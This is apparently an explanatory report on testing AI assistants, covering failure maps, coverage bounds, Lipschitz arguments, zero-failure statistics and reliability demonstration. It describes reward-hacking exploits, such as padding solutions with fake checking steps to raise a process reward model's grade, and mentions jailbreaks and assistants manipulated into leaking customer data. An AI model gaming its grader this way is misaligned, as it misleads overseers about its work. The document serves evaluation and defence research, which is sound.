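Yadav could trace five of the airline defects to particular tests, and four of these had a ceiling at or below the threshold in both suites. That count depends on the threshold. At 5%, only the deleted rule's ceiling is still too low for detection, but lowering the threshold that far adds just one detection. The ceiling is still useful because a developer can calculate it from the intact agent's results alone, before anything breaks.

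The agent passed 27 of the 50 hand-written tasks without the tool, up from 25 with it. Seven of the tasks involved the tool. The intact agent had passed three of them, and without the tool it failed those three. But it also happened to gain a net five passes on tasks that had nothing to do with cancellations. Someone who looked only at the average would have concluded that losing the tool slightly improved the agent.

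Looking only at the affected tests solves this problem. On the 12 generated scenarios that involved the tool, the pass rate fell by 67 percentage points. So the axes were adequate for this defect, and Yadav blames the averaging. A failure map avoids that mistake by keeping a separate result for each cell, unless the company reduces the map to an average severity or a single coverage figure.

Forced transfers differed because the grid had no axis for how a conversation ends. In the hand-written airline tasks, the share of conversations with a transfer rose from 36% to 84%, but only 9 of the 90 generated scenarios mentioned transfers. In a second experiment, with a retail agent, no test in either suite mentioned them, so the ceiling was zero. The agent's pass rate on the hand-written tasks still fell by 17 points, enough to count as a detection. A defect without an axis can therefore show up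 in an average when it affects behaviour everywhere. But the grid doesn't show where to look, and in this case its count of relevant tests wrongly suggested that there was nothing to detect.

Whether the tests caught the forced transfers also depended on the scoring. An automatic check of the final booking barely detected them, because an agent that transfers every customer and changes nothing leaves the booking correct whenever the right action was to do nothing. A language model that read the conversations marked the same agent down by 22 points in the airline scenarios.

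The study is small, and Yadav acknowledges its limits. It covers two domains of one benchmark, with one example of most kinds of defect, and the same model played the agent, the customer and the judge. Each version ran only once on each test. When Yadav repeated the seven hand-written cancellation tasks three times each, the intact agent passed 3 of 21 attempts, all on the same task, while the agent without the tool passed none. Removing the tool did harm performance, but the first run had exaggerated the effect. In the airline scenarios, forced transfers are no longer detected if the threshold is 15% instead of 10%. Yadav also devised the scoring by affected tests after seeing the main results.

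None of this weakens the finding that no scenario exercised the deleted rule, which doesn't depend on how the agent behaved.

### Checking the axes

The company could copy Yadav's method and plant defects in its own assistant. Software engineers call this mutation testing. Zhu and colleagues describe it as putting artificial faults into a program and measuring the percentage that the tests detect, excluding changes that don't alter what the program does. The company might delete a refund rule or let the assistant read another customer's orders, then run the search again. If no quiet cell starts failing after a defect is planted, either the search is too weak or the axes don't lead it to the right requests.

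A good score on planted defects supports the choice of axes only for defects like those the company planted. Someone who forgot privacy when choosing the axes may well forget it again when planting the defects. Yadav reduced this risk by modelling the defects on published studies of how agents fail in practice.

Real failures that played no part in designing the map provide a more independent check. Suppose customers had sent in 50 complaints about the version of the assistant that the search tested. Every complaint will fit somewhere on the grid, because every request has some level of indirectness and claimed authority, so the evidence lies in how the complaints are distributed. If 45 of them fall in the 6 cells where the search found failures, the axes separate failures from harmless requests quite well. If they are spread over the grid in the same proportions as ordinary requests, indirectness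 and claimed authority are weak predictors of where the assistant fails. A serious complaint in a cell where the search found no failures also shows directly that the tests there didn't represent every request in that cell.

A third check is to sort the same tests along different axes, which can change the result substantially. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) grouped 3,139 prompts from earlier searches for harmful answers, using two measures of similarity. One compared numerical representations of the text, and the other used a language model to predict whether two prompts implied each other. The numerical measure produced 167 groups, in which 1.7% of the prompts were off-topic. The implication measure produced 10 groups, with 80.6% of the prompts off-topic, and nearly all the grouped prompts were in one group.

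The grouping method partly explains this. It links prompts in chains, so a series of small similarities can connect two prompts that have little in common. Shelar and Desell used somewhat different settings for the two measures, but the contrast remained when they matched the share of prompt pairs that counted as similar. To judge which prompts were off-topic, they traced each one back to the prompt it came from, compared it with the starting prompts using another model, and read 1,492 doubtful cases themselves. The number of groups depends as much on the measure as on the prompts. Shelar and Desell also caution that a difference in wording doesn't establish a difference in how the model behaves.

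The company could sort its 96 stored tests by what the customer asks for. If 80 were about refunds and none were about other people's data, the map would have a large gap that its visited coverage of 96% did not show. A balanced result would be less informative, because sorting the tests along other axes might still reveal a gap.

Yadav proposes axes based on what the agent does, such as which tools it calls and whether it ends by acting, refusing or transferring the customer. A program can read these from the transcripts, and forced transfers would have had their own cell. A sudden change in how often conversations reach a cell would show that the agent's behaviour had changed, though someone would still have to judge whether it had got worse. Yadav hasn't tested this proposal. Cells for things the intact agent rarely does will also contain few tests and have a low ceiling, so the search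 would have to aim for them.

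## Why covered cells do not bound the worst failure

Suppose the company has solved all of these problems. Its axes separate the failures that matter, its judge makes no mistakes, and someone has justified an upper limit on severity in each of the 96 cells the search visited. Its cleared coverage is then 96%, and only the 4 unvisited cells lack such a limit.

The company can now put an upper bound on the average severity and the number of dangerous cells, but not on the severity of the worst cell. Shihab and Afrin prove that no calculation from the 96% alone can provide that bound. They also prove that two further pieces of information would be enough, but both are hard to get for a system that reads ordinary language.

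### What cleared cells guarantee

Let *ρ* be the cleared coverage and *ε* the severity limit that holds in every cleared cell after the repair. Let *U* be the highest true severity of any uncleared cell before the repair, and *ζ* the largest increase in severity that the repair caused in any uncleared cell. The formulas include *ζ* because training a model to handle some requests better can make it handle others worse. For example, if the company trained its assistant to trust customers who give an order number, the assistant might also trust a stranger who found a receipt.

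After the repair, the following limits hold:

- The worst severity in any cell is at most *ε* or *U* + *ζ*, whichever is larger.
- The average severity of the cells is at most *ρε* + (1 − *ρ*)(*U* + *ζ*).
- The share of cells with a severity above *ε* is at most 1 − *ρ*.

The proof follows from a limit on each cell's severity. A cleared cell has a severity of at most *ε* by definition. An uncleared cell started at *U* or lower and rose by at most *ζ*, so its severity is at most *U* + *ζ*. The worst cell is either cleared or uncleared, so its severity is at most the larger of these two limits. Averaging the limits over all cells gives the limit on the average severity. Only uncleared cells can exceed *ε*, and they make up 1 − *ρ* of the map.

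Suppose *ε* is 0.1 for the company's 96 tested cells. Nobody has tested the other 4, so the company must assume that their severity could be 1, the top of the scale. The average severity is then at most 0.96 × 0.1 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.136, and at most 4% of the cells have a severity above 0.1. But the limit on the worst cell is still 1, as it is for any system scored on this scale.

The average is taken over each cell's worst behaviour and counts all cells equally, although Shihab and Afrin also give a version that weights cells by use. On the company's actual map, cleared coverage is 0%, so the formulas provide no bound.

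The company could limit refunds in the 4 unreached cells without testing them. If its payment software rejects every refund above $50, whatever the assistant promises, then $50 is the largest refund any request can trigger. That limit comes from the design of the payment software and would hold without the map.

### The percentage and the worst cell

The limit on the worst cell's severity doesn't contain *ρ*. The proportional rule mentioned earlier would add it, by claiming that clearing 96% of the cells leaves 4% of the original severity. Shihab and Afrin use one example to rule out this and every other formula that promises a reduction from the percentage alone. Suppose all 100 cells have a severity of 0.9, and the repair brings 96 of them down to zero but leaves the other 4 at 0.9. The worst severity is still 0.9, and it would be the same if the repair fixed 99 cells.

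A formula that depends only on the coverage percentage has to work for every map, so one exception is enough to refute it, even an unrealistic map on which every cell is equally bad. The example also works whichever 4 cells remain, so it doesn't depend on putting the worst cell in an awkward place.

Coverage can still support a weaker claim. If exactly one cell is dangerous and the 4 uncleared cells are chosen at random, there is only a 4% chance that the dangerous cell is among them. But this is a probability, not a limit on severity, and the company's search didn't miss cells at random. It missed the ones that were hardest for it to reach. If requests like these were also rare in the assistant's training, the assistant may handle them worse than most.

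Shihab and Afrin built an artificial map to show how far the proportional rule can be from the truth. Its 576 cells had invented severities, with a few smooth hills of high severity, slight noise and many harmless cells. They ran MAP-Elites with six budgets. After each run, they set the severity of every cell the search had reached to 0.0167 and left the others unchanged. This simulated a repair that cleared every visited cell and did no harm elsewhere.

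| Tests run | Cleared coverage | Worst severity left | Worst severity if the proportional rule held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.0000 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.9542 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.9542 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.6162 | 0.06 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.1490 | 0.02 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.0167 | 0.02 |

At 96% coverage, the average severity was at most about 0.04, but the worst remaining severity was about eleven times what the proportional rule predicts. As coverage rose from 55% to 82%, the search cleared about 155 more cells without affecting the worst one. At 99.8%, only one cell remained, and its severity was still almost nine times that of the repaired cells.

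The experiment checks the arithmetic and illustrates the problem, but it doesn't show how quickly the worst severity falls on a real system. The numbers would change with different hills, and real repairs don't set whole cells to a known value.

### Distance to the nearest test

To limit the worst case, the company needs to know how far any untested request can be from the nearest tested one, and how much worse the assistant's behaviour can get over that distance. The first is the covering radius, *r*, which is the largest distance from any possible request to its nearest test. The Lipschitz constant, *L*, limits the second. If two requests are 0.1 apart, their severities can differ by at most 0.1 × *L*.

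If every tested request has a severity of at most *ε*, Shihab and Afrin prove that

worst severity ≤ *ε* + *L* · *r*.

Any request lies within a distance *r* of some test whose severity is at most *ε*. Severity can rise by at most *L* · *r* over that distance, so the request's severity is at most *ε* + *L* · *r*. If the judge's scores could be wrong, their maximum error must be added to this bound.

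Suppose *ε* is 0.1, *L* is 2, and no request in the 4 unreached cells is more than 0.15 from a test. The worst severity in those cells is then at most 0.1 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.4. With an *L* of 6, the limit would be 1.0, which is too high to be useful. The limit also depends on where the unreached cells are. Scattered cells have tested neighbours on several sides, but a block of cells in one corner contains some requests that are much further from any test. A wide gap between tests inside a visited cell also leaves some requests far from any test.

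The distance between two requests has to account for everything about them that affects severity. The company's 96 tests are close together on the map, but distance on the map can miss some of what affects severity. The supposed manager's request and the supposed police officer's request can lie at the same point on the map, so the distance between them is zero even if the assistant refuses one and grants the other. No value of *L* allows severity to change over a distance of zero.

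### The formula on a real reward model

Shihab and Afrin tried the formula on their process reward models, which grade reasoning. Developers use the grades to choose the best of several answers or to reward a model during training. A model trained this way can learn whatever raises its grade, including tricks that make its answers worse.

The experiment used 107 school mathematics problems with correct solutions and tested 45 edits on each. The map had 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five sizes. One kind of edit added fake checks of the work, and another repeated the wrong answer several times. On the Qwen grader, the 10 failing cells accounted for 44 exploits, meaning edits that made the answer wrong but raised its grade.

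Most of these exploits worked by padding. The overall grade was the average of the grades for the steps, so adding steps with high grades pulled it up. If a solution has *k* steps with an average grade of *a*, and an edit adds *m* steps with an average grade of *b*, the overall grade changes by

*m*(*b* − *a*) / (*k* + *m*).

With four steps averaging 0.7, for example, adding four that average 0.9 raises the grade by 0.1.

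Using the lowest step grade instead of the average blocks this trick, because adding steps can't raise the minimum. This upper limit holds for any padding, including padding nobody has tried, but not for edits that also rewrite the weakest step. In the experiment, switching to the minimum reduced the number of exploits from 44 to 1. On a harder set of problems, it reduced them only from 41 to 19, although the worst increase fell from 0.232 to 0.020.

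To apply the distance formula, Shihab and Afrin set the distance between two cells to 1 if the cells held different kinds of edit, plus a quarter for each step of difference in size. They assumed that a repair would bring *ε* down to 0.02, and they took *L* to be 0.46, the steepest change they had observed. With 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells audited, the radius was 1 and the formula gave 0.02 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.48, which is higher than the worst exploit they had found before any repair, at 0.294. The radius dropped to zero, and the result to 0.02, only when they audited all 25 cells.

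The figure stayed at 0.48 because the 20 cells audited in the experiment were badly spread. With the same distance, auditing just five cells, one medium-sized edit of each kind, would give a radius of 0.5 and lower the figure to 0.25.

Shihab and Afrin give five reasons why even the 0.02 is not a certified limit:

- They gave cells without a known exploit a severity of zero, although a failed search doesn't show that a cell is harmless.
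- The true *L* may be higher than the steepest change they happened to observe.
- Their distance compares cells and not complete solutions, so a radius of zero on the grid leaves most possible edits untested.
- They used failing coverage in place of cleared coverage.
- They had no limit on the harm that a repair might do in other cells.

The last two affect the calculation based on cleared cells, which they also tried on this map. The others undermine the distance formula directly.

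### Repair and re-testing

The figure of 0.02 also depends on a successful repair. To test one, Shihab and Afrin searched 53 of the problems for exploits and found 20, all of which used fake checking steps. They trained the Qwen grader to prefer the correct solutions to the edited ones, while keeping its grades for ordinary solutions stable. They ran new searches on the other 54 problems before and after the repair, with the same budget each time.

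The search found exploits on 8 of the 54 problems before the repair and on 2, 3 or 4 after it, depending on the training run. The worst exploit raised the grade by 0.333 before the repair and by 0.177 to 0.212 after it, so up to about two-thirds of the severity remained. The repair reduced the worst case proportionally less than the number of problems with exploits, and in none of these runs did the worst case come close to 0.02.

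An earlier repair had looked almost complete. The number of exploits fell from 44 to 1, and the largest increase fell from 0.294 to 0.0012. That repair used a different training method, and the searches before and after it weren't matched, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the repair and how much from the test. A company that ran only the earlier test could easily have become overconfident.

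The map was no better a source of training examples than simpler methods. Shihab and Afrin repeated the repair with exploits from random edits, an exhaustive run through the grid, and a search for only the strongest attacks. In every case, exploits remained on 2 of the 54 problems. Training on ordinary solutions alone left exploits on all 8 problems that had them. The improvement therefore came from training on attacks, not from the variety the map provides.

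A difference of one or two problems out of 54 is too small to show that the simpler methods are better. The map also had little opportunity to help in this experiment, since every exploit in the training half was of the same kind. The map might do better where a system fails in several unrelated ways, but these results can't show whether it would.

The repair made the grader better at ranking correct solutions above corrupted ones, but it also raised the grades of both, which made the grades less accurate.

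Shihab and Afrin suggest looking for harm in other cells by running the same search in the uncleared cells before and after a repair. The company could do this for any cell its search can reach. The result would be an estimate of *ζ*, not an upper limit, because either search could miss the worst request. For the 4 unreached cells, the company would first need a search that can reach them.

### The Lipschitz constant of a language model

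In principle, the company could calculate *L* from the assistant's weights. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the methods. Finding *L* exactly for a neural network is generally NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. Exact methods exist for some simple types of network, but they need a lot of computation. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) calls the exact calculation computationally prohibitive for full language models.

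An upper limit is easier to get, because multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives one. But it may be far too high to be useful. If each of 60 layers could double the difference between two inputs, the product would be about 10<sup>18</sup>, even if no difference between real inputs is ever doubled 60 times in a row.

Language models raise a further difficulty because they rely on self-attention, the mechanism that relates the words of a text to each other. Luo and colleagues note that self-attention has no finite constant if inputs can be arbitrarily large. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) replies that this hardly matters in practice, because real models accept only a finite set of inputs. Some finite constant does therefore exist, but the known limit for self-attention grows with the square root of the text's length, so it is ten times higher for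 a text of 10,000 words than for one of 100. The company would also need a constant for severity, which depends on the words the assistant chooses and the judge's score for them, not just on the numbers inside the model.

Even a finite *L* can give a useless limit, as happens with Levenshtein distance. This distance between two texts is the fewest characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Two different texts are at least 1 apart, and their severities differ by at most 1, so *L* can't be more than 1. Every untested request is also at least 1 away from the nearest test, so with an *L* of 1, the formula gives every untested request a limit of at least 1.

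The limit would be useful only if *L* were far smaller, so that changing one character never mattered much. In language, one character can reverse the meaning of a sentence. For example, a customer might paste in a supposed company policy that reads "staff may not share addresses", and changing one letter would turn "not" into "now".

For small models, researchers can calculate an upper limit on the constant. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, did this for convolutional classifiers, which scan a text through a short sliding window, and trained them to keep the constant low. For 38.80% of the news articles in one test set, they could prove that the classifier chose the right topic and would still do so after any one-character change. The figure was 13.93% for two-character changes. These guarantees cover only changes of one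 or two characters to each tested text, and the classifiers are far simpler than a customer-service assistant.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) tried to give guarantees for guardrail classifiers, the filters developers use to catch harmful text. It reports provable regions of failure even in classifiers that had stood up well to attacks, and concludes that searching for attacks can't replace verification. The proofs didn't involve writing prompts, so they may leave open how often real text would fall into such a region.

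### Estimating the constant from tests

Since the company can't calculate a useful *L*, it might estimate one from its tests by dividing the difference in severity between pairs of tests by the distance between them and taking the largest result. Munshi and colleagues estimated a slope of 6.75 for Llama-3-8B on a map with the company's two axes. At that slope, severity could rise by 0.675 across the width of one of the company's cells.

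But an observed slope is only a lower limit on *L*. Suppose two tests are 0.2 apart and have severities of 0.1 and 0.2. The observed slope is 0.5, so with a radius of 0.1, the formula gives a worst severity of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. If an untested request halfway between them has a severity of 0.9, the true *L* is at least 8, and the worst severity is far above 0.25.

More tests can only raise the estimate towards the true value. Keslin (2026) points out in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that nobody can estimate an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant without sampling every point, because the constant is the largest slope anywhere. A tester can instead calculate a value that the true constant exceeds with a stated confidence. Keslin proves that this value approaches the true constant as the number of sampled points grows, but the company can't tell from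 the proof how close the value is after 10,000 tests.

A cleverer search can't get around this either. Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, prove that if *L* is unknown, then for any search and any number of tests there is a smooth function with a narrow spike where the search is unlikely to look, so the search will almost certainly miss the maximum by a large amount. They consider such spikes of little practical interest, and show that a search can find the maximum much faster if the function falls away steadily on all sides of the maximum. Ignoring spikes is reasonable for someone tuning a machine, but in a safety argument a spike could be a single phrase that makes the assistant reveal a customer's address, so the company can't dismiss it without evidence.

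A formula that assumes smoothness can exclude the failure that matters most. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) uses a similar limit, *ε* + 2*L* · *r*, to check a program that predicts how a cart will move. The limit includes a factor of 2 because both the predicted and the real motion can change between tests. For smooth motion, the error in the region checked could be at most 0.933. But the program left out an abrupt reset that makes the motion jump, and the resulting error was 4.2. The limit was calculated correctly, but it did not cover the reset because no finite *L* applies to a jump.

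### The number of tests needed

Even with a known *L*, the company would have to make the covering radius small. Suppose that each request has *d* measured properties, all on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the distance between two requests is their largest difference in any one property. A test then covers a cube with sides of length 2*r*. Covering every combination of properties takes at least

(1 / 2*r*)<sup>*d*</sup> tests.

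For a radius of 0.05, coverage needs 10<sup>*d*</sup> tests, where *d* is the number of properties. Two properties need 100 tests, three need 1,000, and ten need ten billion. With 20 properties, the tests would take about three million years at a million per second.

Malherbe and Vayatis show that no method of choosing tests avoids this growth. With *n* tests, the radius shrinks no faster than *n*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>, so halving it takes four times as many tests with two properties and about a million times as many with 20. They also prove that any search guaranteed to approach the maximum of every smooth function must eventually cover the whole space. Estimating *L* also gets harder as *d* grows, because the pairs of points that reveal a steep slope become exponentially rare.

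Programs that turn sentences into lists of numbers, so that a computer can compare their meanings, typically use hundreds of numbers per sentence. The requests customers send probably fill only a small part of the space of possible lists, and fewer numbers might be enough to describe them. If someone could show this, the number of tests needed would fall sharply.

Until then, the company faces a trade-off. If it measures distance with its two axes, 100 tests are enough for a small radius, but requests at the same point can have very different severities, so no *L* exists. If it adds properties until similar requests reliably get similar responses, *L* may become small enough to use, but a small radius soon requires more tests than the company can run.

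## What a run without failures says about the failure rate in use

Since the company can't limit the worst case, it might settle for the weaker claim that the assistant rarely fails in use. A request that makes it reveal an address could still exist, but hardly any customer would send it. A simple formula gives the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a test run without failures. It works if the tester draws each test independently from the requests customers send, and if the judge recognises every failure. A search for failures builds its tests from earlier ones and tries requests that customers may never send, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly.

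### The zero-failure bound

As in random testing, if a share *p* of requests makes the assistant fail, the chance that *n* independently drawn requests all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

After *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 article in a medical journal. The bound is just under 1% after 299 clean tests and 0.1% after 2,995. It applies to the combined rate of all kinds of failure, including kinds nobody has seen.

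The bound means that if the failure rate were 1% or higher, a run of 299 tests without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%.

The company could apply the formula in each cell, which would take 29,900 clean tests for the whole grid. But every bound has a 5% risk of error. If all 100 cells had a true failure rate of 1%, about five of them would still pass by luck. To be 95% confident that all the bounds hold, the company has to divide the 5% risk among the 100 cells. Each cell then needs 757 clean tests, or 75,700 in total. To bound only the assistant's overall failure rate at 1%, the company needs 299 clean tests drawn from all its customers' requests.

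Missed failures weaken the bound. If the judge catches a share *t* of failures, a clean run bounds *p* × *t*, so the company has to divide that bound by *t* to get a bound on *p*. The weakest judge that Gao tested caught 6% of failures. With that judge, 299 clean tests would support a bound of about 17%, compared with 1% if the judge caught every failure.

### Why the tests in a search don't count

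The company's archive holds 96 elites, and its search ran many more tests than that. Neither number can serve as *n*.

If a cell's elite isn't a failure, no other test the search ran there was one either, so an archive without failures means that none of the search's tests found one. The number of elites is only the number of visited cells, not the number of tests. But counting every test as independent would also be wrong, because the tests are related. Munshi and colleagues built their tests from 100 starting prompts over 15,000 rounds of alteration. Half of the alterations moved the prompt along one of the map's axes, and a tenth rephrased it without changing its intent. If a request is harmless, a paraphrase of it probably is too, so testing both gives less information than testing two unrelated requests.

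Even 15,000 independent tests would be weak evidence about any single cell. Spread over 625 cells, they would average 24 per cell, and a cell with no failures in 24 tests could still have a failure rate of up to about 12%. On GPT-5-Mini, the search filled 452 cells. If all the queries had landed evenly in those, each cell would have received 33, and a cell with no failures could still fail on one request in twelve.

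Statisticians correct for related tests with a "design effect". If tests come in families of *m*, and results within a family have a correlation of *k*, then *n* tests are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*k*)

independent ones. In one of Kaur's examples, families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 cut the number by a factor of 3.4. The company's 299 tests would be worth about 88, and the bound would rise from 1% to 3.3%. If each of the 100 starting prompts in the language-model study had 150 descendants with the same correlation, the 15,000 queries would be worth about 940. Nobody has measured the real correlation. Kaur also warns that putting the reduced number into the zero-failure formula is only an approximation.

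A language model can answer the same request differently each time. Kaur discusses a test of Claude 2 that Anthropic reported in 2023. The company sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and four prompts drew at least one response that counted as harmful. This puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. The failure rate for users depends on the share of responses that are harmful, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. For one of the four prompts, about half of the responses counted as harmful. A company that tests each request once could easily miss a failure that occurs in one in ten responses.

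Kaur proposes counting a search that adapts to its results as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred probes, each based on the answer to the last. With *n* = 1, the zero-failure bound is 95%. This bound limits the chance that another search of the same kind would find a failure, and it has no direct connection to the failure rate in use. Five searches without a failure, each started from scratch, would lower the bound to 45%, and it would take 59 to bring it below 5%.

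The company can avoid these problems by using the search only to find failures, and then drawing a fresh random sample of real requests to estimate how often the assistant fails.

### Weighting the cells by use

A system's operational profile is the probability distribution of the requests it meets in use. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, state that in statistical testing a tester must generate each case with the probability it has in real operation.

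On a failure map, the operational profile gives each cell a weight. Let *w*<sub>c</sub> be the share of customers' requests that fall in cell *c*, and *p*<sub>c</sub> the share of those requests that make the assistant fail. The risk in use is then

∑<sub>c</sub> *w*<sub>c</sub> *p*<sub>c</sub>,

where ∑ means that the products for all the cells are added together. Visited coverage ignores these weights and counts every cell as a hundredth of the map.

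Suppose the company had justified a limit of 1% on the failure rate in each of its 96 visited cells. It has no results for the other 4, so it must allow for a failure rate of 100% there. If those 4 cells receive 0.1% of customers' requests, the failure rate in use is at most 0.999 × 1% + 0.1%, or about 1.1%. If they receive 30%, it could be as high as 0.7 × 1% + 30%, or 30.7%, even though visited coverage is still 96%.

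Cells the search couldn't reach may still be common in real use, because a program that rewrites prompts may be bad at producing the short, misspelled messages that real people type. The company can check by sorting a random sample of real requests into the grid. If none of 3,000 requests falls in the 4 cells, their share of use is below 0.1% by the zero-failure bound. If some do, the company can use them as the tests its search failed to write. It would have to repeat the check from time to time, because a new product or a new group of customers can change the weights even if the assistant stays the same.

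The mix of requests inside a cell also matters, since one cell can contain both refund requests and requests for other people's addresses. So 299 tests without a failure in a cell give a 1% bound on *p*<sub>c</sub> only if the tests are drawn from the mix of requests that the cell receives in use.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use a similar calculation for machine-learning components in safety-relevant systems. They divide operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, estimate the failure rate in each, and weight each estimate by how often its situation occurs. Each estimate has an uncertainty score. For a component that either succeeds or fails, the score typically starts at 1 with no data and falls to 2/(*n* + 2) after *n* observations, or about 0.08 after 24. When they tried this on a program that detects people and vehicles in road images, they found situations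 where the program performed poorly and gaps in the data that a single overall failure rate had not shown.

Reporting only the weighted sum can also hide such problems. If one cell receives 0.1% of requests and the assistant fails on all of them, this adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall risk, but the customers in that cell never get a correct answer. A wrongly promised refund and a leaked address also count equally in the sum, unless the company weights each failure by its severity.

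### The argument that attacks are harsher than use

A developer might reply that the search consisted entirely of attacks, which customers rarely attempt, so if the assistant survives them, it should surely cope with ordinary use.

Kaur points out that a test run without failures does not by itself limit the failure rate in use, because failing inputs can be almost absent from the tests and very common in use. Suppose a company changed its returns policy last month and its assistant still quotes the old one. Attackers have no reason to ask about returns, but 5% of customers do. A test made up of attacks could find no failures while the assistant gives a wrong answer to one customer in twenty.

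A limit requires a link between the two distributions. Suppose no request is more than *C* times as likely in use as in testing. The failure rate in use is the total probability of all the failing requests. Each of these is at most *C* times its probability in testing, so

failure rate in use ≤ *C* × failure rate in testing.

If 2,995 independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate in testing is at most 0.1%. If *C* is 10, the failure rate in use is at most 1%. If *C* is 1,000, the limit is 100%, so the tests don't rule out any failure rate in use.

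*C* is likely to be large if the search spreads its tests evenly over the grid, because each of the 100 cells then receives 1% of the tests. If 30% of customers' requests are plain questions with no claim of authority, and these all fall in one cell, *C* is at least 30. If the search can't reach a cell that customers use, no finite *C* exists. The company also can't measure *C* for individual sentences, since most will occur only once. It would have to compare broader groups of requests and assume that the mix within each group is similar in the tests and in use.

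Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 questions that real people had asked chatbots. The harmful prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real questions. The tests therefore differ from ordinary use, though the prompts may be closer to what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

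*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) calls this the threat-model coverage gap, meaning the difference between the population a threat model covers and the population a system is deployed to. It compares the problem to medical trials that excluded women, which could be sound for their participants and still leave out many of the people who later took the drug. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise treat an attack success rate as an estimate that is meaningful only for a stated distribution of attackers' goals.

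Attackers can also change the distribution. If someone posts a working jailbreak online, a request that nobody was sending may soon become common, and a value of *C* based on last month's requests no longer holds.

### Very rare failures

Suppose the assistant handles a million requests a month, and the company wants it to leak a customer's address less than once a year. The failure rate would have to be below one in 12 million, and supporting that claim would take about 36 million tests without a leak.

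Aviation engineers have faced this problem for decades. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours, so a single copy on a test bench would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. Road tests of automated vehicles would need enormous mileages for the same reason.

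Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month needs only 16 days of testing. A chat assistant nearly fits this exception because the company can run many copies at once. At five seconds per test, 1,000 copies would finish 36 million tests in about two days.

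The tests would then be cheap, but the company would still need 36 million realistic requests, equal to three years of its traffic. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, staff would have to read 360,000 of them. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe this shift in safety engineering generally. Faster computers made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt became whether the test equipment and the method for deciding which results are correct can be trusted.

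Their earlier work shows how slowly confidence grows. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, imagine an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time *t*<sub>0</sub> without failing. Under their model of ignorance, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

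After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. A 50% chance of a billion more failure-free hours requires observing a billion failure-free hours first.

Finding and repairing faults doesn't remove this difficulty. In one project that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, and each later repair removes a smaller share of the risk. A repair can also cause failures elsewhere, so the company has to run the new version for a long time without failures before trusting it. Tests done before the company repaired the 6 failing cells can't simply count towards that run.

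*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, recommends probabilistic testing but describes demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way as very difficult. Other writers have said that Littlewood and Strigini set a fixed limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini reject this in their 2011 article, because what a company can show depends on the system and on how much evidence it has the resources to collect.

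### What earlier evidence adds

The company may have evidence about its assistant besides the test results. For instance, it may have designed the assistant so that the software releases an address only to a logged-in customer. Bayesian inference can combine such evidence with the test results. The assessor describes their pre-test beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the results.

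A full prior gives a probability for every possible range of failure rates, and nobody has evidence that detailed. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced, the assessor states only what the evidence supports. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of being 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001. The method then finds the least favourable prior that is consistent with that statement.

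Suppose an assessor has a confidence of *a*, before testing, that the failure rate is no higher than a design goal *g*. The company needs the rate to be no higher than a looser limit *b*. After *n* clean, independent tests, the lowest confidence in *b* that fits this belief is

*a*(1 − *g*)<sup>*n*</sup> / [*a*(1 − *g*)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup>].

This comes from two pessimistic assumptions. The first is that if the assistant meets the goal, it only just meets it. The second is that if it misses the goal, its failure rate is as low as an unacceptable rate can be, just above *b*, so it often produces long runs without failures.

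For a goal of 0.01% and a limit of 0.1%, the formula gives these numbers:

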